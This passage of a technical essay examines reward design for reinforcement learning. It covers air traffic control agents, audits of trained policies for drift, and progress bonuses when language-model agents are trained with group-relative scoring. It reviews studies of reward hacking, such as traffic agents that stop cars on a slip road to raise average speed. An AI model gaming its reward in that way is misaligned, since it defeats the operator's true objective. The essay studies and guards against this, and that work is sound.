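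With 81 instructions for two aircraft, at least one aircraft must have received more than the 29 allowed. The agent then loses the 5 points for giving few instructions and the 20 for meeting every criterion. But discounting reduces those 25 points to about 1.2 at the start of a 300-step episode, so the clearest statement of the workload target became one of the weakest parts of the reward.

Carvell and colleagues note that avoidance makes the task much more complex but do not explain why avoidance took so many more instructions. The weights may have contributed. When two aircraft are 50 miles apart and due to pass within 5 miles of each other, the weighted separation term subtracts 0.49 points per step, while one more turn in a burst subtracts 0.3. After the turn, the centreline term gives the agent an incentive to return the aircraft to its route, perhaps into the same conflict. To see whether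 this happened, a designer would need a breakdown of the reward at each instruction.

### Fuel and distance

The paper reports instruction counts, success rates, training rewards and minimum separations, but not fuel use or distance flown, so it is unclear whether the damped policy burned more fuel than the undamped one. It may have burned less, because weaving lengthens a flight.

The centreline term does discourage shorter routes. Suppose a route bends by 60 degrees and an aircraft flying at 450 knots cuts the corner, leaving the centreline 20 miles before the bend and rejoining it 20 miles after. It flies 34.6 miles instead of 40 and saves about 43 seconds. It stays within 8.7 miles of the centreline, which is still inside the airway, but it spends 46 steps off the line and loses about 19 points before discounting.

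The shortcut also replaces one 60-degree turn with two 30-degree turns, which adds 1.1 points to the damping penalty. An operator might accept one more instruction to save 5.4 miles. But the agent would take the shortcut only if the designer added a penalty of about 3.8 points per mile flown. Over a 120-mile crossing, that penalty would total about 450 points, far more than the bonus for arriving.

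The experiments on climbing and descending have a similar problem. Their main reward term is

$$r_v = e^{-|\Delta|/40} - 1$$

where $\Delta$ is the difference between the level the agent has assigned and the level at which the aircraft should leave the sector, in hundreds of feet. For an aircraft at 30,000 feet that should leave at 10,000, the term subtracts 0.99 points at every step until the agent assigns a lower level.

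Jets generally burn less fuel at high altitude, so an efficient flight stays high as long as possible. At 2,000 feet per minute, the descent takes 100 steps, which leaves about 60 to spare in a 160-step crossing. Waiting those 60 steps to descend would lose about 60 points before discounting, more than all the terminal bonuses combined. The same term suits an aircraft that has to climb, because climbing early gets it to efficient altitudes sooner. Both terms are myopic reward design, since they measure how close the aircraft is to its target now without accounting for when it needs to get there.

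### What an instruction count misses

Although the damping term is dense, it improved the metric the researchers cared about because it measures something close to that metric. But instructions are only a proxy for workload. *Using Air Traffic Control Taskload Measures and Communication Events* (Manning, Mills and colleagues, 2002), a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration, tested how good a proxy they are. Sixteen controller instructors watched recordings of real traffic from four sectors run by the Kansas City control centre. Every four minutes, they rated from 1 to 7 how hard they thought the controller was working.

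The researchers then tried to predict the ratings from recorded data. A measure based mainly on instructions to pilots explained 43% of the variation. A measure of traffic activity, based mainly on the number of aircraft and the controller's computer entries, explained 65%. Together they explained 72%. Instruction counts therefore help predict workload, but traffic activity was a better predictor, and the two measures overlap in the variation they explain.

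Instructions were also a small part of the talk. In an average four-minute period, the recordings contained 25 transmissions, including those from pilots and other controllers, but only 3.8 instructions of this kind. The rest included pilots' requests, advice and readbacks, in which pilots repeat what they have heard. An agent could halve the number of instructions and leave much of the other talk unchanged.

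The recorded rate gives a rough benchmark for the simulated policies. Averaged over 30 minutes, the undamped policy issued about 15 instructions per four minutes, the merged steering policy about 1, and the merged avoidance policy about 11. The avoidance policy issued almost three times as many instructions for two aircraft as the Kansas City controllers did with up to five or six at once. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because real aircraft can follow their routes without instructions, whereas the agent had to steer its aircraft around every bend. Even so, the avoidance policy's 81 instructions per episode do not look like a normal workload.

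Manning and colleagues analysed only 40 four-minute periods, all from one control centre and with fairly low workload. Their instructors also rated other people's workload rather than their own. Later work by Crutchfield supports the main point. It compared several ways of predicting such ratings in two simulated scenarios, and the best models counted the controller's activities and weighted them by priority. Such models would weight a routine turn and an urgent one differently, which the damping term does not do.

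The relationship may not be linear either. Fürstenau and Radüntz (2021), in *Power law model for subjective mental workload*, found that controllers' ratings of their own workload followed a power law in the amount of radio communication. Unless the exponent is 1, halving radio communication does not halve the workload rating. An instruction count can show that one policy needs fewer calls than another, but workload may not fall by the same percentage as the number of calls.

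Experts can assess some of what the counts leave out. For a companion study, *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Carvell, Thomas and colleagues (2026) adapted the practical exams that NATS gives its trainees. Instructors graded two programs, neither trained by reinforcement learning. Falcon searches for efficient flight paths, and Hawk follows rules that its developers drew from interviews with controllers.

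Falcon never let aircraft come too close in its three exams, yet the assessor failed it on safety because it had not always ensured that they would stay apart. It also failed on controlling technique, which the researchers explain by its tendency to prefer highly optimised paths to orderly, repeatable methods. A designer who replaced the centreline term with a fuel penalty might therefore get shorter flights that controllers find hard to follow. The centreline term may be valuable partly because it makes flights predictable, so it may be more than a shaping term. If so, the designer should measure predictability and give it a weight that the operator has agreed to.

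Hawk also failed on safety, but it passed the other three areas seven months later, after its developers acted on the written feedback. Instructors' grades are slow to collect and not perfectly consistent. Across 19 exercises, each graded by at least seven instructors, the average rank correlation between instructors was 0.59. The exams also left out radio communication and human factors, so they check safety and technique but provide little information about workload.

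### Rewards in other air traffic studies

Other researchers have included fuel or energy use directly in the reward. Isufaj, Aranega Sebastia and Piera (2021), in *Towards Conflict Resolution with Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents, one per aircraft, to resolve conflicts taken from real European traffic. Their reward subtracts points for fuel burned, distance from the planned track, deviation from the best speed, new conflicts, and the complexity of the traffic left behind. The complexity term represents controllers' workload by counting the aircraft that a manoeuvre affects, directly or through other aircraft, rather than the instructions given. It gives less weight to more remote effects.

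The agents resolved 93% of conflicts. They could act every 15 seconds but usually needed only one action, typically a small turn. Penalizing fuel use and deviation from the track may therefore keep the number of instructions low without a damping term, at least when there is only one conflict to resolve. However, because the reward penalizes deviation as well as fuel use, it still discourages shortcuts that save fuel.

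*Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (Murthy, Gao and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest measurements of one reward term crowding out another. The researchers simulated 136 air taxis over South Austin, Texas, each of which could fly at one of five altitudes between 1,000 and 3,000 feet. Flying higher reduces noise on the ground but adds about 5% to a trip's energy use for every 500 feet. The researchers trained policies with different weights on noise, separation and energy, two terms at a time, and tested each policy over 100 episodes.

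When the reward gave most of the weight to separation and a little to noise, aircraft flew high, descended to avoid each other and then climbed again. When the separation weight was 0.8 or less, leaving 0.2 or more for noise, they stayed at 3,000 feet even when other aircraft were in the way, and breaches of the 150-metre minimum distance increased.

The published formulas suggest why. The noise penalty runs from 0 at 3,000 feet to 1 at 1,000 feet, and descending from 3,000 to 2,500 feet adds about 0.18. The separation penalty for one nearby aircraft at the same altitude rises from 0 at 2.5 kilometres to only 0.1 at 150 metres, because the researchers scaled it for up to ten neighbours. Comparing the two for a single step gives the distance at which descending becomes worthwhile:

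| Separation weight | Noise weight | Distance at which descending pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 2.3 km |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.4 km |
| 0.64 | 0.36 | About 150 m |

Below a separation weight of about 0.64, a single neighbour never justifies the extra noise, even inside the minimum distance. These distances are only a guide, because a trained policy is optimised over more than one step, but they change in the same direction as the measured safety. Because the two penalties have different scales, a weight of 0.8 is a weaker preference for safety than it sounds.

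Noise is a real objective because residents care about it, not a shaping term overriding the true reward, but the arithmetic and the lesson for choosing weights are the same. Energy use conflicted sharply with noise but only mildly with separation, because aircraft could stay low and climb only to avoid each other. Murthy and colleagues tested these trade-offs on the same traffic schedule they had used for training, so the exact thresholds may not hold in another city or on a busier day.

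## Checking a trained policy for drift

The eight design-time checks depend on the designer guessing what an agent might learn. After training, the designer can measure what it did learn. An audit for drift has five steps:

1. At every checkpoint (a saved copy of the policy), log each reward term's total before weighting, and log the operational metrics separately.
2. Plot the shaped return against each metric and look for the point where they part.
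3. Retrain with one term removed.
4. Compare pairs of trajectories (records of single episodes) that differ only in the suspect behaviour.
5. Repeat the audit with longer episodes and under new conditions.

### Where the return and the metrics part

Suppose an agent trains without discounting on the earlier aircraft reward (10 for arriving, 0.05 for each step near the track, −0.05 per kilogram of fuel). The designer runs five checkpoints on the same 100 test flights and averages the results.

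| Checkpoint | Flights that arrive | Steps near track | Fuel | Shaped return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60 | 300 kg | −11.5 | −14.5 |
| 2 | 60% | 120 | 180 kg | 3.0 | −3.0 |
| 3 | 95% | 140 | 110 kg | 11.0 | 4.0 |
| 4 | 98% | 250 | 130 kg | 15.8 | 3.3 |
| 5 | 98% | 560 | 290 kg | 23.3 | −4.7 |

All the metrics improve up to checkpoint 3. After that, the shaped return keeps rising even though fuel use rises too, because the track bonus outweighs the fuel penalty. Between checkpoints 3 and 4, the track bonus adds 5.5 points to the return and extra arrivals add 0.3, while the extra fuel subtracts 1.0. A designer who plotted only the arrival rate would see it rise to 98% and stay there, and would miss the increase in fuel use, so each metric needs its own plot.

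Unweighted totals are more useful than weighted ones because they keep their meaning when the weights change, such as when a schedule raises the weight on fuel during training. The designer can also apply new weights to old flights without rerunning them.

Small differences between checkpoints may be due to chance. If fuel use varies by about 40 kg from flight to flight, an average over 100 flights is uncertain by about 4 kg, so a rise of 20 kg is probably real. An operator who needs a policy immediately could use checkpoint 3, but the later behaviour would still receive a higher reward, so further training would lead back to it.

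*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) reports this pattern in Riverraid, an Atari game in which the player flies a plane over a river. The true reward was for staying alive while moving smoothly, but the training reward gave smoothness too little weight. Both rewards rose at first, but with more training the true reward fell.

A correlation between the two returns is a poor substitute for the plot. Pan and colleagues ran 30 episodes with a single saved policy and correlated its training return with its true return. For most of their flawed rewards, the correlation was clearly positive even after the agent had learned to exploit the reward. This correlation compares a policy's episodes only with one another. If all the flights follow the track, those that wander least may score best on both returns, even though they all burn more fuel than a direct flight.

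### Finding the term responsible

Retraining without the track bonus tests whether the bonus caused the extra fuel use. If fuel use falls and arrivals do not, it probably did. If the new agent never finds the exit, the test is mostly uninformative, because the bonus may have been necessary for learning and harmful afterwards. The designer can then restart from checkpoint 3 and continue training without the bonus.

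Removing one term at a time can also miss the cause. If two shaping terms each favour the track by 2 points, either one alone outweighs the direct flight's 1.5-point lead, so removing just one doesn't change the preferred route and both look harmless. A run with no shaping guards against this mistake.

Retraining is expensive, and it does not explain individual decisions. Reward decomposition can do that from a single training run. Instead of one Q-value (estimated return) for each action, the agent learns a separate one for each reward term, and chooses the action with the highest sum:

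$$Q(s,a) = Q_1(s,a) + Q_2(s,a) + \dots + Q_n(s,a)$$

After each step, the algorithm moves every estimate towards its own target,

$$r_k + \gamma\,Q_k(s', a^*)$$

where $r_k$ is the weighted reward from term $k$ and $a^*$ is the next action with the highest sum. All the estimates have to use the same $a^*$. If each used the next action that was best for its own term, they would describe different policies, and their sum would overstate what any one policy could earn.

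Hermans's Delft thesis, *Towards Explainable Automation for Air Traffic Control using Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2021), applied decomposition to resolving conflicts between aircraft. Hermans tracked the training error separately for three terms, which cover losing separation, taking any action other than doing nothing, and deviating from the flight path. The following invented figures show how an auditor could use estimates for those terms. Each figure is the estimated value of turning minus the estimated value of doing nothing.

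| Situation | Separation | Instructions | Flight path | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic ahead | +5.0 | −1.5 | −2.5 | +1.0 |
| No traffic nearby | 0.0 | −1.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

The agent turns in both situations, and the total advantage of turning is the same, but in the first it turns to avoid another aircraft and in the second to tidy its path. For the collision-avoidance policy that issued 81 instructions per episode, counting each kind of turn would show how many were related to other traffic.

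The separate estimates are the agent's predictions and may be wrong, so the designer should compare them with the logged totals. They also describe decisions under the current reward, so they cannot show what the agent would have learned without one of the reward terms.

### Comparing matched flights

At checkpoint 5, many flights circle near the track before leaving. To test whether the reward encourages this, the designer saves the simulator's state just before a circle begins, then resumes the flight from that state twice, once with the circle and once without, in the same wind and traffic. The loophole check described earlier uses the same kind of edit, but here the designer also compares the true return and the metrics.

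Suppose the circle takes 60 steps and burns 30 kg. It adds 3.0 points of track bonus and subtracts 1.5 for fuel. This confirms the drift, because the circle raises the shaped return by 1.5 and lowers the true return by 1.5.

The comparison sometimes shows that the reward is not at fault. With a discount factor of 0.99, flying a circle 100 steps from the exit would lower the shaped return from 5.2 to 4.0, because it delays the arrival reward. An agent that circled anyway would be failing to maximise its reward, so the designer should look for the fault in the learning.

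*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) uses similar comparisons to repair a reward function automatically. The program trains an agent on the designer's reward and pairs its trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates human drivers. A judge picks the better trajectory in each pair. The program then learns a correction to add to the reward, retrains the agent and repeats the process.

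The trajectories in these pairs differ in many ways, so a judgement does not identify which step was at fault. The program therefore favours small, targeted corrections. Where the original reward already ranked a pair correctly, the program is biased towards leaving the rewards unchanged. Where the ranking was wrong, it is biased towards lowering the rewards in the rejected trajectory rather than raising those in the preferred one. Both biases weaken as training continues, in case they are mistaken.

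On four simulated tasks, this method did as well as or better than every alternative the researchers tried, including learning a reward entirely from comparisons. However, the judgements came from a program that knew the true reward, with some random error added, and each result is an average of only three runs. In the blood glucose task, performance eventually deteriorated when the researchers trained for longer on the repaired reward, so a repaired reward needs to be audited too.

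### Why a weak agent can pass

Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine flawed rewards for four simulators, covering road traffic, a pandemic, blood glucose control and Riverraid. Some gave the right outcomes the wrong weights. Others replaced an outcome with something related to it, or measured it in only part of the area that mattered. As agents grew more capable, the true reward fell under five of the nine. In four of those five, it fell suddenly because the agents switched strategies. The researchers chose these flaws for study, so five in nine doesn't estimate how often rewards fail in practice.

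The clearest case is a motorway with a slip road. The agent controls the acceleration of a few cars, and a standard model of human driving controls the rest. The objective is short journeys without much acceleration, but the training reward uses average speed instead of journey time. Agents with small neural networks merged their cars onto the motorway, which slightly slowed the cars already there. Agents with larger networks stopped their cars on the slip road and kept them there. Average speed rose because the motorway traffic no longer had to make room, but average journey time also rose because the stopped cars never arrived.

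An invented example shows why stopping earns more reward. Suppose there are 20 cars on the motorway and one on the slip road. If the car on the slip road merges, all 21 travel at 24 metres per second. If it stops and the other 20 speed up to 26, the average is 20 × 26 / 21, or about 24.8. A stopped car can lower the average speed by at most one part in 21, but its journey time can grow without limit.

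An audit of the small agent would have found nothing wrong, because the agent drove sensibly, its return rose with training, and journey times were acceptable. The reward already favoured stopping, but the agent had not found that strategy. When the researchers later needed an example of an acceptable policy for this reward, they used a network with only four hidden units.

A clean audit is therefore evidence about the agent that the designer tested, and weaker evidence about the reward. The designer should repeat the audit after any upgrade to the agent, not just after enlarging the network. When Pan and colleagues let the traffic agent control its acceleration more finely, its training reward stayed about the same while the true reward fell. In the pandemic simulator, more testing of the population gave the agent better information but slightly lowered the true reward, again with little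 change in the training reward. The designer should therefore keep monitoring the metrics even when the shaped return is flat.

Because the changes were sudden, extending a trend from smaller agents would not have predicted them. A designer can prepare by also training and auditing an agent more capable than the one intended for use. Another option is to script the suspect behaviour, as was done before training, in this case by parking the car on the slip road. Scripting doesn't require a capable agent, but the designer has to think of the behaviour first.

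Longer test episodes can reveal harm that doesn't show up in short ones. If a car stays stopped throughout a one-minute test, the measured delay is at most a minute, so the penalty looks small. In the glucose task, the policy makes a decision every five minutes for 5,760 steps, or 20 days, so a one-day test would cover only a twentieth of an episode.

New conditions should include a different or more detailed simulator where one exists. Jagtap (2026) warns in *Glass-Box Deep Reinforcement Learning for High-Speed Flow Control* that an agent can learn to exploit numerical errors in simulated airflow. For example, if the simulation damps turbulence too strongly, a controller may appear more effective than it would be in a wind tunnel. Testing the same policy on a finer grid can reveal this, but running more episodes in the original simulator would reproduce the error.

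### Using a reference policy

An operator cannot always measure the true outcome after a change. Pan and colleagues therefore tested alarms that compare a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. They scored each alarm by the chance that a randomly chosen bad policy would get a higher suspicion rating than an acceptable one, so guessing would score 50%. Across three alarms and five tasks, the scores ranged from 45% to 89%, and every alarm fell below 60% on at least one task.

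*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) gives a reason why comparing actions can fail. In the glucose task, a policy that gives slightly less insulin than the reference policy at each step takes similar actions, but over time the patient's glucose moves far outside the healthy range. The paper recommends comparing how often the two policies reach each combination of state and action.

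Their paper also defines reward hacking. A training reward counts as a reasonable proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that a reference policy visits. Hacking occurs when an agent trained on that proxy gets a lower true return than the reference policy. In ordinary human driving, for example, higher average speed correlates with shorter journey times. The correlation breaks down when the agent does something human drivers rarely do, such as stopping indefinitely on a slip road.

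The definition leads to a test for when a higher proxy return guarantees a higher true return. Let $r$ be the correlation under the reference policy, and let $\Delta$ be the gain in average proxy reward, in standard deviations of that reward under the reference policy. The true return is certain to improve if

$$\Delta > \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}$$

Here $\chi^2$ (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy's mix of states and actions departs from the reference. Suppose the new policy visits only situations that take up half of the reference policy's time, and visits them in the same relative proportions. Then $\chi^2$ is 1, and with a correlation of 0.8, a gain of more than 0.6 standard deviations is enough. If those situations take up only 1% of the reference policy's time, $\chi^2$ is 99 and the required gain is about 6 standard deviations. If the new policy enters situations the reference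 policy never reaches, no gain is enough, because the correlation contains no information about them.

To keep agents in familiar situations, Laidlaw and colleagues penalized them for departing from the reference policy. They tested this in three of Pan's simulators, training five agents with each method. The table gives median true returns, in thousands for traffic and glucose.

| Task | Reference policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty | True reward |
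|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 | −2.65 |
| Glucose | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 | −43.4 |

Training on the proxy alone badly harmed the true objective in all three tasks, which supports the earlier finding that such rewards can do so. The penalty prevented this harm, but in the pandemic task it also prevented most of the possible improvement. The comparison somewhat overstates how well the penalty works, because the researchers report the setting that scored best on the true reward. A designer who needed this method might not be able to measure that reward.

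The results also show that relying on one run is risky. Another version of the penalty had a median of −1.34 in traffic but a standard deviation of 22.6. Four good runs and one about as bad as training on the proxy alone would produce roughly those figures.

The definition sets a low standard for an audit of fuel use. If the airline's existing procedure has a true return of 3.0, checkpoint 4, with a return of 3.3, does not count as hacking, even though it burns 30 kg more fuel than a direct flight and more than checkpoint 3 did. Comparison with the reference policy is useful for detecting serious failures, but the designer still needs to compare each checkpoint with the best earlier one and with any known better policy.

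*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, April 2026) used the same simulators and found that agents trained with the earlier penalty still entered some situations that the reference policy had not visited, partly because the network that estimates the departure from that policy had not been trained enough. The paper's method trains the agent against the worst reward that still has the assumed correlation with the proxy. If the reward is a weighted sum of known terms, the method also finds the weights of that worst reward, and an auditor can use them to see which terms leave the policy most exposed.

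The version that uses known terms lost some of its advantage when the researchers judged it by a reward that included terms not used in training. Like the other follow-up studies, this one focuses on remedies, so the evidence for sudden changes as networks grow still comes mainly from the 2022 experiments.

### When the metric is incomplete

All these comparisons assume that the true reward or the metrics include what matters. When the return and a metric diverge, the metric may be the flawed measure. For instance, the centreline term may make flights predictable enough to justify the extra fuel, but a fuel log would not show that benefit.

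The glucose simulator shows how serious this objection is. Pan and colleagues trained the agent to reduce health risk but treated the patient's costs as the true objective, taking the position of someone who struggles to pay for treatment. At the prices they used, one emergency visit costs as much as about 4,200 units of insulin, and the larger agents' extra insulin cost more than it saved. Laidlaw and colleagues trained on cost and treated health as the true objective. The same agent could therefore pass a drift check under one study's true objective and fail it under the other's.

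Their pandemic example is similar. The more capable agent imposed restrictions early, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It did better on the health and economic measures, and scored worse on the true reward only because that reward also included a political penalty for imposing restrictions before the public could see a reason for them.

Human judges can notice qualities that a formula leaves out. In *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025) trained a drone to fly repeated vertical loops. Their hand-made reward favoured speed around a circle and penalised jerky commands and sideways distance from the circle's plane. A person compared pairs of 1.25-second clips and expressed a preference in 924 pairs. The reward ranked the clips the same way in 561 of those pairs, or 60.7%. This gives a Trajectory Alignment Coefficient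 of about 0.21, where random choices would average zero.

The judge had designed the reward, so unfamiliarity with the task cannot explain the disagreement. Some of it may come from the choice of clips. The program selected many pairs because its learned reward models disagreed on them, and those pairs were probably close calls. The camera angle may also matter. The reward's penalty for being one metre out of the plane cancels its bonus for six metres per second of speed around the circle, but a viewer watching from the side might barely notice that metre.

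A policy trained only on the human preferences flew the loops in simulation and on a real 220-gram drone. The same method also taught a vertical figure of eight without any hand-made reward. This shows that the preferences were enough to teach the manoeuvre, but not that they produced a better result than the hand-made reward. The policy trained on that reward also flew the loops on the real drone, and no independent judges compared the two.

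Merk and colleagues point out that people watching a drone cannot see its energy use or exact rates of rotation. Human judgement is therefore an incomplete measure, as is a fuel log, but the two leave out different things. An auditor can use both by asking the operator to compare matched flights, first without the numbers and then with the fuel, delay and instruction counts. If the operator still prefers the flight that burns more fuel, the true reward is probably missing an outcome the operator cares about.

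An incomplete metric can still be useful evidence because the agent was not trained to improve it. The evidence is weaker if the designer repeatedly uses the same fuel figures from the same flights to choose reward weights and checkpoints, since those choices may then suit only those flights. Reserving some flights, and if possible one metric, only for the final audit preserves an independent check.

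## Dense progress rewards for language-model agents

Researchers now use reinforcement learning to train language models for long tasks that require tools, such as repairing software or planning a trip. As with the aircraft, success is often too rare to learn from, so designers add a bonus for progress. But under a common method of scoring attempts, a bonus of almost any size can become the only thing the model learns from.

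*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual set-up. The state is the prompt plus everything the model has written so far, and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). The reward is typically zero until the end, and the discount factor is commonly 1 because every episode has a length limit. An agent with tools also reads the output of its commands, so one attempt can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

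### Scoring attempts against their group

In group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), one of the dominant methods, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and the program compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. With $G$ attempts and rewards $R_1, \dots, R_G$, the advantage of attempt $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G) + \epsilon}$$

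The standard deviation in the denominator measures the group's spread, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of tokens in attempts with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens in attempts with a negative advantage.

Suppose one of eight attempts passes and earns 1, and the others earn 0. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the pass has an advantage of +2.65 and each failure has −0.38. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the model learns nothing from the attempts even though they take just as much computing time.

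If the agent passes with probability $p$, all $G$ attempts in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. Hu, Pramanick and colleagues (2026) point out in *TEV* that every attempt fails in 66% of groups of eight when $p$ is 5%, and in 92% when $p$ is 1%. With groups of 16, the figure is still 44% when $p$ is 5%. They also ran 24 groups of eight on a task that involves rebuilding a damaged data warehouse. None of the 192 attempts passed, so the agent would have learned nothing from a reward for passing.

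Designers can discard such groups and sample other tasks, which works well when the groups are uncommon. On the hardest tasks, this discards most of the data, so designers add partial credit to give failed attempts different rewards.

### When a tiny bonus becomes the whole signal

Suppose all eight attempts at a software repair fail, but four run the test suite and earn a bonus of 0.01 each. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.005. The table compares this group with one in which four attempts pass and there are no bonuses.

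| Group of eight | Advantages after dividing by the spread | Advantages without dividing |
|---|---|---|
| Four pass, four fail | +1 and −1 | +0.5 and −0.5 |
| All fail, four earn 0.01 | +1 and −1 | +0.005 and −0.005 |

After the division, the model learns to run the tests as strongly as it would learn to pass them. A smaller bonus would have the same effect. If every attempt fails and attempt $i$ earns a bonus $\lambda b_i$, where $\lambda$ is the weight, then

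$$A_i = \frac{\lambda\,(b_i - \bar b)}{\lambda\,\text{std}(b) + \epsilon} \approx \frac{b_i - \bar b}{\text{std}(b)}$$

where $\bar b$ is the average of the $b_i$. The weight cancels unless it is so small that $\epsilon$ matters.

One pass in the group shrinks the effect. If one attempt passes and four of the seven failures earn the bonus, the failures with the bonus are only 0.03 ahead of those without it. In the all-fail group the gap is 2.0, about 66 times as large.

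The break-even weights calculated earlier for the aircraft therefore offer little protection. They keep the total returns in the right order, but the program discards the scale of the return whenever only the bonus varies. The effect fades as the agent improves, because at a pass rate of 50% fewer than one group in 200 fails completely. The true reward can therefore replace the bonus as the main influence on training if the bonus leads the agent towards success, but otherwise the pass rate may never rise enough.

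Some variants leave out the division. Dr. GRPO only subtracts the group's average, and RLOO compares each attempt with the average of the others. DAPO keeps the division but discards groups in which every reward is the same. A bonus can get an all-fail group past that filter, because attempts with different bonuses no longer have identical rewards. The designer can apply the filter to the true reward instead, but then the model again learns nothing from those failures.

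Leaving out the division restores the bonus to its intended weight relative to passes elsewhere in the batch. This helps less if almost every group fails, because common optimisers such as AdamW scale each update by the recent size of the gradients. A long run of tiny signals can therefore still change the model a lot.

Potential-based shaping adds the same constant to the total reward of every attempt at a task, so if every attempt in a group fails, their total rewards are still identical. A designer who wants failed attempts to receive different totals has to give up policy invariance.

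### Four rewards for a travel planner

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compares four rewards on TravelPlanner, a benchmark in which an agent uses six search tools to plan a trip. A program checks the plan against commonsense rules, such as not repeating a restaurant, and against the user's constraints, such as a budget. The plan succeeds only if it passes every check.

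The dense reward adds up all the scores, including the share of checks passed in each category. The semi-sparse reward gives one point for passing all the commonsense checks, another for meeting all the user's constraints, and a third for doing both. The success-only reward gives 1 for a successful plan and 0 otherwise. The staged reward uses the dense version for two passes through the training data, the semi-sparse version for two, and the success-only version for the last. All four come at the end of the attempt, so "dense" here refers to how finely the reward is graded.

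The researchers trained models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. Each model first learned to imitate a stronger model's successful attempts, and then trained on 1,000 invented requests in groups of eight. The table gives the success rate on 1,000 test requests, followed by average accuracy on seven sets of factual questions that the agent answers by searching Wikipedia.

| Training | 1.5 billion | 3 billion | 7 billion |
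|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 6.9% / 11.5% | 12.2% / 30.7% | 19.7% / 41.9% |
| Dense | 33.1% / 24.3% | 47.0% / 31.6% | **62.8%** / 36.7% |
| Semi-sparse | 30.1% / **25.6%** | 48.2% / 34.2% | 58.9% / **42.9%** |
| Success only | 33.8% / 21.8% | 46.6% / 31.6% | 60.9% / 38.7% |
| Staged | **34.9%** / 16.9% | **49.9%** / **35.0%** | 57.0% / 41.1% |

Wu and colleagues conclude that small models need staged guidance, that larger ones do better with the dense reward, and that rewarding success alone is suboptimal. Their results support the last claim only weakly. Rewarding success alone was never the best option, but it came second at two of the three model sizes. At 7 billion parameters, it trailed the dense reward by only 1.9 points. With 1,000 test requests, the sampling error on such a difference is about 2 points, and each figure seems to come from a single training run.

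Imitation probably explains why rewarding success alone worked so well. If every request were equally hard, a model that succeeds on 6.9% of them would fail a whole group of eight 56% of the time, while one that succeeds on 19.7% would do so only 17% of the time. Enough groups therefore contained a success to learn from.

The choice of training tasks had a much larger effect than the choice of reward. With the staged reward, the 3-billion-parameter model reached 49.9% when trained on a mixture of easy, medium and hard requests, but only 25.9% when all the requests were hard. The four rewards differed by 3.3 points at that size. Discarding uninformative groups, as DAPO does, helped the smallest model. With the semi-sparse reward, it reached 36.9% using DAPO and 30.1% using GRPO, though DAPO took 183 GPU-hours instead of 164. At the two larger sizes, GRPO did better than DAPO.

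At 7 billion parameters, the dense reward raised the share of plans that passed every commonsense check to 87.4%, from 78.3% with the success-only reward. The success rate rose only from 60.9% to 62.8%, so most of the additional plans that made sense still failed one of the user's constraints. The semi-sparse reward raised the commonsense figure further, to 89.8%, but its success rate was 58.9%, so an operator who watched only the commonsense score would have picked the reward with the lowest success rate of the three.

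Outside travel planning, the dense reward lowered the largest model's accuracy by 5.2 points compared with imitation alone. Wu and colleagues think overly dense rewards tie the model too closely to the format of the training task. The evidence for that explanation is mixed. Rewarding only success, the sparsest option, also lowered the largest model's accuracy, by 3.2 points, but for the smallest model the dense reward generalised better than the success-only reward. The safer conclusion is that success on the training task did not predict accuracy elsewhere. At 1.5 billion parameters, for example, the reward with the highest success rate had the lowest accuracy of the four rewards on the factual questions.

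### A progress score that keeps its final value

Hu and colleagues built 1,170 practice tasks for agents that work through a command line. They started each task from a complete, correct answer, derived the input files from it, and then damaged the files in known ways. Because the correct state after each stage is known, a program can score the agent's files after every turn without using another model to judge them.

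The score is a potential $\Phi$ between 0 and 1. It adds up weighted checkpoints, each of which counts for no more than the weakest of its prerequisites, so a correct summary built on a wrong table earns nothing. In the warehouse task, attempts tended to stop at levels such as 0.26, with every table partly loaded, or 0.69, with the layout and the main records complete. The shaping reward at each turn is the change in potential, so the total for an attempt is

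$$R = \text{pass} + 0.25\,\Phi(s_T)$$

where $\text{pass}$ is 1 or 0 and $s_T$ is the final state of the files.

Hu and colleagues keep the final potential instead of setting it to zero, so that failed attempts have different totals. They acknowledge that this changes the objective. Any attempt that passes still earns 1.25, while one that fails earns at most 0.25, so giving up a pass for more partial credit cannot increase the reward for any single attempt.

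The ranking of policies can still change, because a policy is judged on its average over many attempts. In an invented example, policy A passes 10% of the time and its failures end at a potential of 0.9, while policy B passes 20% of the time but its failures end at 0.1.

| Policy | From passes | From failures | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 × 1.25 = 0.125 | 0.90 × 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.203 | 0.328 |
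| B | 0.20 × 1.25 = 0.250 | 0.80 × 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.020 | 0.270 |

The reward favours A, even though A passes half as often. Hu and colleagues prove that such a reversal can occur only if the pass rates differ by less than 20 percentage points. This limit is reassuring for an agent that usually succeeds, but an untrained open model passes at most about one long task in ten, so in most of the comparisons that matter early in training, the difference is small enough for a reversal to be possible.

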